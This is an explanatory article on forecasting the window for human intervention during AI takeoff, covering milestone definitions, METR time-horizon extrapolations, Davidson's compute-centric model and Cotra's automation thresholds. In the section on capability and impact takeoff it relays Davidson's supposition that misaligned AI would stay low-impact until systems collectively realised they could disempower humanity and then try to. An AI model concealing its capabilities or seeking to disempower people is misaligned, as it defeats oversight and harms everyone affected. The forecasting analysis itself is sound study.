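# Start and end milestones for measuring the window for human intervention in AI takeoff

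## What an intervention-window figure measures

An intervention window is the time when people can still change how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) turns out. It opens with an event that makes action urgent or possible, such as the arrival of AI that can do a programmer's job, and closes with an event after which action no longer works. Most writers place the window inside the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability in important work to far beyond it. Published estimates of the window's length range from a few months to many years, partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve and partly because they choose different start and end events.

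One forecast can give very different windows, depending on which milestone marks the end. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, assumes that a superhuman coder (AI that outdoes the best human programmers in AI research) exists in March 2027, and estimates when stronger systems would follow. Its median dates are July 2027 for AI that can do all of AI research and April 2028 for superintelligence. Counting from March 2027, the window is about 4 months if the chance to act ends at the first of these milestones and about 13 months if it ends at superintelligence.

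### The feedback loop

Estimates like these rest on the idea that AI speeds up AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which better AI amounts to a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds better AI. They focus on software because an improved model can be used for research almost immediately, while a better chip design takes years of manufacturing and construction to put to use. Several frictions slow the loop: ideas get harder to find, experiments use up computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and training runs can take three months or more.

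Whether the loop accelerates or slows down depends on r, the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues model the period after full automation with the growth rate of software quality S proportional to S^(λ−β), where λ captures how much extra research labour adds, β captures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before. Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, progress runs ten times faster after about 17 months. That figure is uncertain because the 90% credible interval for r extends below 1 in two of the three areas, and the calculation leaves out limits on computing power and data. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that productivity gains from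 AI had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but were probably approaching it.

Forecasters often summarize the feedback loop with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI's help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 5, one week of research with AI achieves what would otherwise take five. To estimate the calendar time between two milestones, forecasters divide the time human researchers would need on their own by the multiplier, which rises over that period.

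### The window and the usable window

Let O be the date of the opening milestone and C the date of the closing milestone. The intervention window is

W = C − O

Nobody knows either date in advance, so W is a probability distribution rather than a single number. Subtracting the median opening date from the median closing date gives the median window in *Takeoff Forecast*, where the opening date is an assumption, but it can be badly misleading when both dates are uncertain. Suppose three futures are equally likely, with opening dates of 2028, 2030 and 2034 and closing dates of 2029, 2035 and 2036. The median dates are 2030 and 2035, five years apart, but the windows are one, five and two years, so the median window is two years. The average window does equal the difference between the average dates, but averages are of little use here because a modest chance that superintelligence arrives after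 2100, or never, outweighs all the other possibilities.

It also matters whether early dates go with short windows. In the successor model from AI Futures (2025), the group behind AI 2027, simulations in which AI masters coding early also tend to have fast takeoffs. Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, isn't sure this is right. He partly expects a late takeoff to be extremely fast, because so much computing power would have piled up by then.

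W also takes for granted that people can start acting on the day the opening milestone falls. Often they won't know about it. Let A be the awareness date, the day a named group (a government, say, or the public) learns that AI has reached the opening milestone. For that group, the usable window is

U = C − max(O, A), or zero if the result is negative

where max(O, A) means the later of the two dates. Here is an invented case. An AI company's internal system reaches the opening milestone on 1 March, and the closing milestone falls on 1 September of the same year, so W is six months. The company's safety team sees the test results the same afternoon and has all six months. The national legislature learns of the system from a report that the company publishes on 20 September. For legislators the later date is 20 September, C minus that date is minus 19 days, and the usable window is zero.

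Such a delay is quite plausible. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their research systems internally first, and that a great deal of automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, add in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that outsiders inferring the level of automation from indirect signals would get far less reliable answers than the laboratories. The formula does not count early warning, though. If a group sees the milestone coming, A falls before O and the usable window equals W, even if the group has spent the intervening year preparing.

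### The milestones and their order

Most models expect the main capability milestones in roughly this order:

- 20%-AI: AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value.
- Automated Coder (AC): AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff.
- Superhuman coder (SC): AI that does the best human coder's work in AI research, much faster and in many copies.
- Superhuman AI researcher (SAR): AI that does the job of the best human AI researcher, so that a company can automate AI research fully.
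- Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR): AI vastly better than the best human AI researchers.
- 100%-AI: AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI): AI vastly better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

Tom Davidson developed the two percentage milestones for the funder Open Philanthropy. In Davidson (2023), *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, "readily" means that switching to AI would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. The other milestones come from Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at AI Futures.

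Other closing milestones concern power and have no fixed place on this list. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. Loss of control is when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. The point of no return is when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk, which may happen long before any visible takeover.

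Coding is part of AI research, so by definition a superhuman coder (SC) cannot arrive after a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The two can arrive together, though. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a 15% chance that the first SC will already be an SAR or very close to one, partly because people are bad at guessing which skills will turn out to be hard. In that case, the window from SC to SAR would have little or no length.

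The order of the remaining milestones depends on guesses about which work AI will master first. Davidson expects AI research to be automated ahead of the wider economy because there is plenty of code to train on, the work is mostly digital, and researchers face few barriers to using AI in their own work. An AI company might therefore stop needing human coders before AI could do 20% of the world's cognitive work. Even a system that far surpasses every human at AI research might be mediocre at much else, and AI Futures describe their translation from research ability to general ability as very rough. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in narrow domains such as hacking and mathematics long before it does so generally. A superhuman hacking system could conceivably give its owner a decisive advantage while still falling short of SAR.

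A milestone's definition can also change while its name stays the same. *Takeoff Forecast* requires a SAR to work 30 times faster than the best human researcher, with 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. AI Futures later dropped both requirements and required only that a SAR match a staff made up entirely of people as good as the project's best researcher. Other things equal, AI meets the weaker definition sooner, so a window that closes at SAR gets shorter even if expectations about the pace of progress stay the same.

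### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Every milestone on the list above describes what AI can do, but its effects on the world may come at different times. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* separates capability takeoff, how fast AI's abilities grow, from impact takeoff, how fast its effects grow. When 20%-AI arrives, it could automate a fifth of cognitive work, but employers might have automated hardly any of it. Davidson measures impact takeoff by economic growth. His window starts when world output grows by 5% a year, compared with roughly 3% recently, and ends at 20%, a pace at which he expects people to be struggling to keep up.

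Impact can lag behind capability. Regulation and safety concerns may keep capable systems out of use for decades, and physical inputs can limit output. Going from 100 billion human-level AIs to 1 trillion might raise world output by much less than a factor of two, because cognitive work can't replace materials such as those needed to build a house. In 2023, Davidson roughly guessed that AI that stays aligned with human intentions would take about 3 years to go from 20%-AI to 100%-AI, but that its actual use would take about 10 years to spread from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. For misaligned AI, he expected impact to grow faster than capability, because human decisions about deployment would keep its effects small until the systems collectively realised that they could disempower humanity and tried to do it.

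Mixing the two schedules can give a meaningless result. Davidson warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do, and he put about 15% on AI adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy before it could disempower humanity (a guess he called especially non-robust). If the window opens when AI visibly moves the economy and closes when AI becomes able to take over, W is negative whenever the economic effect comes second.

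### Where the measure came from

The practice of timing the gap between two levels of machine ability owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Katja Grace's reading guide, *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom asks how long it will take to get from general human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The speed mattered from the start because institutions would have time to react to a slow takeoff but practically none to react to a fast one.

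Bostrom models the rate of improvement as optimisation power (the effort going into making the system smarter) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to make the system smarter). Effort climbs steeply after what he calls crossover, the point where the system does most of the work of improving itself. Crossover is a forerunner of the milestones for automated research. Grace was not persuaded by the argument for a fast or moderate takeoff. She thought its most controversial step was the claim that human-level AI would either be close to crossover or grow explosively without it.

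Bostrom's endpoint, strong superintelligence, is also further off than the ASI of AI 2027. Strong superintelligence vastly exceeds the combined intellect of present-day humanity, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland require roughly that AI be twice as far above the best professional as that professional is above the median one. An early definition from Cotton-Barratt and Ord, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, follows Bostrom's fairly closely but offers a second endpoint, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. That endpoint belongs to impact takeoff, and on Davidson's guesses for aligned AI it could come years after the capability endpoint.

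By 2020 there were about a dozen definitions of takeoff, many of which did not measure an interval of time. Eliezer Yudkowsky's hard takeoff involves a single system that quickly outgrows the world's ability to control it. The economist Robin Hanson instead expected many projects to advance more or less together, but he thought the world economy might come to double in a matter of months. For Paul Christiano, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Tobias Baumann proposed looking at how quickly the share of economic activity due to autonomous AI rises, and allowed for measuring time by the pace of economic or political change instead of by the calendar. "Continuous" takeoff describes only the shape of the curve, and Davidson put about 15% on a takeoff that has no sudden jumps but lasts less than a year. So "slow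 takeoff" indicates little about the length of a window unless its definition is given.

### A window for whom, to do what?

One objection to all of these measures is that calendar time is the wrong unit. The 2019 forum post *Redefining Fast Takeoff* argues for counting how much useful alignment work people could do between human-level AI and superintelligence. If automation made every computer scientist 100 times as effective, a few months might yield decades' worth of research at the old pace. A commenter replied that nobody knows how much work alignment requires, and that human output in a crisis is hard to predict, citing production during the Second World War. Without those two numbers, it makes sense to want more calendar time. This seems right in practice, but the post's point still holds for comparisons between groups.

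An action fits only if the usable window for the people taking it is at least as long as the action's lead time. A laboratory's safety team learns of a milestone first, can use the new systems in its own work, and may need only a few weeks to change how the company monitors its agents. A legislature learns late, and its procedures do not speed up as AI progress does. Chan and colleagues expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, and note that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish. If a law needs 18 months from first draft to enforcement, a 13-month window is too short for it, even if the legislature learns of the milestone on the first day.

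The closing date also depends on the action. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives examples of actions that people can only work on before the explosion, including agreements to share power after human-level AI and reform of slow-moving institutions. The window for these closes when the feedback loop starts, though in AI 2027 the measurement begins at much the same event. Chan and colleagues likewise write that the window for action may close once an intelligence explosion begins, but they leave a precise definition of such an explosion to future work.

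## Opening the window when AI can do all the coding

Many forecasters start measuring the window when AI can do all the programming at a leading AI company. They expect AI to master coding before the rest of AI research, partly because a computer can often check whether a program works. AI Futures began with a version of this milestone called the superhuman coder (SC) in April 2025. In December 2025, it adopted a version with a much lower bar, the Automated Coder (AC), as its headline milestone.

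### Two definitions of full coding automation

The SC definition below comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland and the AC definition from AI Futures.

| | Superhuman coder (SC) | Automated Coder (AC) |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Coding tasks in AI research, such as setting up experiments, but not choosing them | All coding at the AI company |
| Number of copies | 30 agents for every human researcher | No minimum |
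| Speed | Each agent finishes tasks 30 times faster, on average, than the company's top coder | No minimum for any one agent |
| Total output | Set by the copies and speed above | As much as the human coders would produce without AI |
| Computing power | 5% of the company's budget | 5% of the company's supply |

At a company with 100 researchers, an SC means 3,000 agents, each as productive as 30 top coders, which together could do the work of roughly 90,000 top coders. An AC only has to match the programmers the company already has. Any SC would easily pass the AC test, so AC arrives no later than SC.

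*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the part of AI 2027 that estimates when SC will arrive, gives a rough idea of the gap between AC and SC. Lifland thought it would take about 7 months at the 2024 pace of progress, with an 80% interval of 1 to 48 months, to get from AI that codes at human cost and speed to AI that is 30 times faster with 30 times as many copies. If the closing milestone stays the same, opening the window at AC instead of SC makes it longer by about that much, or by somewhat less if AC-level systems are already speeding up research.

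The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a simpler version of the AC test, which is whether the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The choice is hypothetical. A company that reached AC might well keep its engineers, because people and AI together could still do better than AI alone, so there may be no layoffs to mark the date.

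### Dating the milestone with time horizons

To estimate when AI will get there, forecasters have mostly relied on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a set success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the results. In its usual form the curve is

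P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a human t hours, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which P is 0.8, which is always shorter than h.

If the horizon doubles every D months, then

months until the milestone = D × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

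Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They had to guess the horizon SC would require. Jurkovic guessed 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland guessed 10 years, with an 80% interval from 1 month to 1,200 years. Lifland's figure is so high partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. He thought 6 months would be enough on a realistic mix of tasks, timed against the best humans with strong incentives.

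They were also unsure whether the doubling time would hold. Lifland gave a 45% chance to a constant doubling time, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and 10% to a slowdown. The choice greatly changes the dates the formula gives for their figures. These dates count from March 2025, assume a working year of 2,000 hours, and leave out any speed-up from AI's help with research.

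| Required 80% horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | April 2031 | April 2028 |

If the doubling time stays constant, disagreement about the required horizon shifts the date by more than two years. If each doubling takes less time than the last, it shifts the date by eight months, because the total time can never exceed ten times the first doubling time. The horizon would then become infinite after 45 months, in December 2028, so any threshold would be reached by then.

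### How far the date moves

With its parameters at their medians, the full AI 2027 model put SC in January 2027 if doubling times shrink and in September 2028 if they don't. Both dates are much earlier than in Lifland's row of the table, mainly because the model also included a large AI speedup of research on the way to SC. The model that replaced it in December 2025 put SC in December 2031.

Changes to the modelling explain more of this five-year shift than new evidence about AI does. AI Futures attributed about two years to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before SC arrives. Revised parameter values, slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and a new limit from the computing power that experiments need each added about a year. Part of the shift came from correcting a programming error. Lifland and Jurkovic give an example in which AI halfway to SC should have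 multiplied the pace of progress by 1.87, but their code multiplied it by 3.06. They estimate that the error made their SC median about nine months earlier.

The new model's forecast still depends mostly on the shape of the growth curve. With Kokotajlo's settings, assuming that every doubling takes the same time delays AC by five years, to 2034. Shortening that doubling time to about 4 months, which is closer to the recent trend, brings AC back to 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026, points to the parameter that controls whether doublings get easier. Changing that parameter alone can move AC from 2028 to 2049.

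Kokotajlo's case for shrinking doubling times is theoretical. He expects AI to eventually outperform people on coding tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite at some date, which can't happen if the doubling time stays constant. The argument seems sound, but it doesn't establish whether doubling times will start to shrink in 2027 or 2045. The data don't settle this either. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, but so have scores on other benchmarks that nobody expects to reach infinity. Kokotajlo leaned towards a different explanation for the faster growth, that companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and couldn't keep doing so at the same rate.

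Errors in METR's measurements matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That is about 1.2 doublings, or 5 months at a doubling time of 4 months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, METR may have used stronger people to time the harder tasks, an untested problem that could change the doubling time.

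*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI models and finds that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So growth in horizons up to 30 minutes is weak evidence of how fast later doublings will come.

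### The 2026 forecasts

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that METR (2026), using a new set of tasks, lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. Newer models then continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

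Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he requires for AC from 3 years to 1, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about 6 months if his new doubling time stays constant. So perhaps a third of his revision came from changing his mind about what counts as AC-level ability.

The switch from SC to AC also makes some slippage in forecasts harder to see. In April 2025 Lifland's overall median for SC was 2030, and a year later his median for AC was mid-2030, even though AC is an easier milestone.

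By August 2026 the AI Futures Project no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone, because it is unclear which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite horizon does. The group now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus one would then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AC would arrive around May 2028.

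Nobody knows today's uplift very well. A METR study of developers found 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4, which is probably too high. If the other two numbers stay the same, an uplift of 1.04 puts AC in spring 2030 and 4 puts it in September 2027. In the full model, AI's help compounds, which brings the date forward. According to output that a reader copied into the comments on the AI Futures Project update, Kokotajlo's uplift-based median was October 2027, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031.

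Time horizons, uplift and a third method, extrapolating AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates for AC, which encouraged the group. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three methods feed into the same model of research and computing power, and the group concedes that it may have unconsciously chosen parameters to fit its existing views. By comparing events with the AI 2027 scenario, the group also estimated that AC would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace. All of these forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so their dates are too early if governments or companies slow it down.

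The newest results are mixed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse at work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

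AI could reach AC despite poor research judgement, because AC covers only coding. But it would still have to work from vague descriptions without ready-made tests, as programmers do. In 2025 Lifland estimated that AI would need about 6 months at the 2024 pace to learn to do this, and professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch estimated about 18 months.

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark trend is misleading. On OpenAI's internal tasks, the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam attributes this to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks that a machine can score. The data cover only four months at one company, but the tasks are close to those an AC would have to take over. If the gap persists, AC will require a longer benchmark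 horizon than Kokotajlo's one year and will arrive later.

### Why AI-written code doesn't make an Automated Coder

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The share of code AI writes can be higher than the share of the work it can do alone, so Anthropic may be further from AC than this figure suggests. If a programmer plans a component, sets up the files and lets AI write every line, AI's share of the code is 100%, but the company still needs the programmer.

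More code also doesn't mean proportionally more research. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, starts from Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He models a researcher's output as

Y = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

where β is the share of time spent on coding before AI. With β at one half and no speed-up outside coding, 8 times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output. The answer hardly changes if coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other.

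The bigger doubt is whether a line of code is still as valuable as it was before AI. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Adjusting for more verbose code lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2, and his final estimate for coding agents alone is 2.5. Other METR staff disagree with his assumptions.

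The speed-up from AI is a reasonable way to forecast AC, but even a very large one wouldn't prove that AC had arrived. One reader of the August forecast objected that making programmers faster doesn't show that AI can work without them. A reply in the same discussion was that AI will take over gradually, so the speed-up is a fair proxy. In METR's simpler model, if AI handles a share f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest, the speed-up is 1/(1−f). Applied to coding, this means a 20-fold speed-up still leaves 5% of the work to people. The company could remove its programmers and pass the AC test only if AI can also do that 5%, even slowly. Otherwise, the work would stop without them.

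### A milestone only the company can see

Full coding automation is a good milestone for opening the window. It should come before AI can do all of the research, so people would still have decisions to make, and it is close to the feedback loop. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that an SC would make coding about 100 times faster but software progress only about 5 times faster, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to discuss the results. AC gives a longer window than SC, and its bar is low enough that a government waiting for it would have some warning of what comes next.

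The trouble is that outsiders can't see it happen, because companies use new systems internally first. Lifland and Jurkovic put the lag before public release at about 1.2 months, with an 80% interval from about a week to 6 months. A study by METR in November 2026 shows how much access an outside check requires. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report, METR spent 11 weeks on confidential research, interviews and performance data from unreleased Anthropic models. It concluded that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions at the key stages of training. As the blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, along with the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI stands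 for recursive self-improvement, AI building better versions of itself.)

Public benchmarks can't fill the gap either. On the task set METR used before its November update, measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kokotajlo now requires a far longer horizon of one year, at a higher success rate. In December 2025 he worried that METR would more or less stop measuring horizons by 2027, because it costs more to build longer tasks and to time people doing them. METR has extended the task set instead, but the problem gets worse each time the horizon doubles.

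Even the company might not know the date. The AC test compares AI working alone with people working without AI, and no leading company will run its whole operation both ways. A company could assign some projects to AI agents and others to programmers who can't use AI, then compare the results. Without such a trial, it would be guessing from uplift surveys and counts of merged code, the same evidence that outsiders argue about now.

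AC may also come late in the process it is supposed to mark. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI might have caused about 80% of the acceleration, though it called that share uncertain. If this is roughly right, the feedback loop was already running more than a year before the end of 2026, and a window that opens at AC misses that time.

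## Opening the window when AI does part of the research

AI can speed up research long before it can replace a company's programmers, so some forecasters open the window when AI can do only part of the work. In his 2023 model, for example, Tom Davidson measures the time from 20%-AI, when AI could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, to 100%-AI, when it could readily automate all of them.

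### What counts as 20%

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that people do with their brains or could do remotely. Even a plumber's job includes some, such as making sense of what the plumber sees. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020. The milestone requires that a profitable switch to AI be possible within a year, and that there be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does the task now.

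World output was about $100 trillion a year when Davidson wrote, and about half of it went to workers. AI that automated 20% of their work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year if companies used it wherever it was profitable. He estimated that AI in 2023 could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson calls the 20% starting point "fairly arbitrary". He thought 5% was too low because a single success, such as self-driving vehicles, might be enough to reach it, and 50% was too high because AI might already be transforming the world by then. These are good reasons to avoid 5% and 50%, but 10% or 30% would be about as easy to defend. Starting at 10% would lengthen the window and starting at 30% would shorten it, with no change in the forecast.

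### How the model turns a gap into years

Davidson treats the window as a distance to cross at a certain speed. The distance is the extra "effective compute" needed to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that could readily perform all cognitive tasks, compared with AI that could perform only 20% of them. Effective compute combines the amount of computation in a training run with the quality of the algorithms:

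effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

His best guess was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ arithmetic operations, and that training AI able to do 20% of tasks would take 10³², a gap of a factor of 10,000.

Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for that number is thin. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which implies a factor of about 90,000. Comparisons of brain size and IQ suggest a factor of only about 100. The gap could also be small if companies find it so hard to hand over part of a job that by the time AI can do 20% of the work, it is nearly able to do all of it. It could be large if the hardest tasks require AI to train on work that takes months. He considered any factor from 10 to 100 million plausible.

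The next step is the speed if people do all the research. Davidson expected world spending on AI chips to double about every three years, computation per dollar to double about every three years at first and then faster, and software quality to double about every 2.2 years. Together these add about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Companies can also gain about one order of magnitude by using a larger share of the world's chips for a single training run, but they can only do that once. In the simplest version of his calculation,

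years from 20%-AI to 100%-AI ≈ (gap in orders of magnitude − 1) ÷ 0.4

With his best-guess gap of 4, the window is 7.5 years, which he rounds to 8. With a gap of 2 it is 2.5 years, and with a gap of 8 it is 17.5 years. So uncertainty about the gap alone makes the longest plausible window seven times as long as the shortest.

Then Davidson adds the loop from automation back to progress. Suppose AI takes over a share x of research tasks. People can then concentrate on the remaining tasks, which speeds up research by at least 1/(1−x). The gain can be larger because AI can do its own share in far greater volume than people could, but the tasks that still need people hold it back. With his best guess about how much they hold it back,

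1/(1−x) ≤ speed-up of research ≤ 1/(1−x)³

| Share of research tasks automated | Smallest speed-up | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |

Faster research improves software and chips, so companies can train AI that can do a larger share of the tasks, and this speeds up research again. Automation also makes the economy grow faster, which provides more money for training runs. The model separately assumes that investment jumps once investors recognize AI's potential. In the simulations, automation shortens the window by a factor of about 2.5.

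| Version of the model | Years from 20%-AI to 100%-AI |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, people do all the research | 8 |
| Full model, people do all the research | 12 |
| Full model, AI automates more and more research | 5 |
| Median of many simulations with uncertain inputs | 3 |

The full model is slower than the simple calculation before automation because it includes more bottlenecks. The last step, from 5 years to 3, has two causes. If AGI turns out to need little computing power, the gap can't be very wide, so the median gap in the simulations falls to about 3.3 orders of magnitude. In some simulations, AI research is also much easier to automate than other work.

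The model leaves out several things that could lengthen or shorten the window, including delays between developing an AI system and using it. It doesn't represent training data separately. It also assumes that abilities improve smoothly with research effort, so it can't produce a sudden jump. Davidson adjusted the results by eye to allow for some of this.

### Two windows and their odds

Davidson's companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gives separate odds for tasks in the whole economy and for tasks in AI research. Both sets are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The bottom row shows how the odds for the whole economy change if AGI needs about 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶.

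| Window | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 100% of tasks in the whole economy | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| 20% to 100% of tasks in AI research | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Whole economy, if AGI is easier to train | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The median window is about 3 years for the whole economy and about 5 years for AI research. The research window is longer because it starts earlier, when AI still helps researchers only a little. Davidson expected AI to automate its own field before most others. A cautious guess was that AI would be doing 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research by the time it could do 20% of the world's, which would make research about 1.3 times as fast. A bolder guess was 40% of research tasks and a speed-up of 1.8 times. If the bolder guess is right, a window measured from the economic milestone starts when research is already running at nearly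 twice its normal pace, and leaves out the slower period before that.

He also gave about a 40% chance to the window for the whole economy lasting more than 5 years. His main reason was that AI may be much better at some tasks than at others, so it could reach 20% automation by methods that bring it no closer to 100%. He compares this with farming, which employed most people in 1700. Machines may since have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive work people did then, but no one has come close to automating the rest. The arguments from brain size don't account for this because they put intelligence on a single scale.

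AGI can come later even when the window is shorter. When Davidson kept the difficulty of training AGI fixed and made the window two years shorter, 100%-AI arrived three years later. The opening milestone must have moved five years later, because AI that helps with research arrives later and speeds up research less before AGI. Which future is better depends on who is preparing. In the future with the shorter window, a government that won't act until 20%-AI arrives has two years less to prepare, while a group that is already preparing has three years more.

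### AI that could do the work and AI that does it

Davidson's 3-year figure covers what AI could do, but he expected the actual use of aligned AI to take about 10 years. New technologies usually take decades to show up in economic growth, workers and organisations that AI threatens will try to block it, and people will probably hesitate to hand over decisions even when the evidence shows it's safe.

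He wasn't confident in the 10-year figure, though. Companies may hold back their best systems at first because they'd rather use them to build better ones. Once that effort stalls, they might deploy far more capable AI all at once. Superhuman AI could also get past obstacles that stopped earlier systems, for example by persuading regulators, in good faith, to allow wider use.

Other people expect a much slower spread. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, said that many people who want AI to advance faster think society will take 50 or 100 years to absorb its benefits, and would like to cut that to perhaps 35. They argue that electricity, television and computers transformed daily life, but growth in the richest economies stayed at about 2% a year. People on the other side point out that growth was far slower before the Industrial Revolution, so 2% isn't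 a natural limit.

This disagreement matters a lot if the window opens when AI is actually doing 20% of the world's work. In Davidson's median estimate, 100%-AI comes about 3 years after 20%-AI. If employers take longer than that to give AI the first 20% of the work, the window opens after AI can do everything.

The problem is much smaller inside AI research. Davidson expected the use of AI there to stay fairly close to what it could do, because companies face less regulation and have strong reasons to use their own systems. The amount of research AI does is therefore a rough guide to how much it could do. That makes AI research a better place than the whole economy to look for an early opening milestone, provided the companies share what they know.

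### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra's thresholds compare a field's output with and without its people. She described them in *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, using farming as an example. Tractors and combine harvesters have raised farm output enormously, but if nobody could do any farm work, they would stand idle and output would fall by 100%. Farming will reach adequacy when machines can produce even a little without people.

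| Threshold | Test for AI research | Cotra's timing in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI makes some progress with no people at all | Within a couple of years, possibly already |
| Parity | Removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people | Perhaps a couple of years after adequacy |
| Supremacy | Removing the people would speed progress up | Within another year |

At parity, people may still be better than AI at many important tasks, and losing them would still hurt research, but their work as a whole matters less than AI's. At supremacy, research becomes like chess, where a human partner adds nothing to a strong program's play.

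The length of the window depends heavily on which threshold opens it. If it closes at supremacy, opening it at adequacy gives at most about five years from early 2026 on Cotra's figures, and about three years once adequacy arrives. Opening it at parity leaves a year or less. Cotra says that when people expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple their median forecast.

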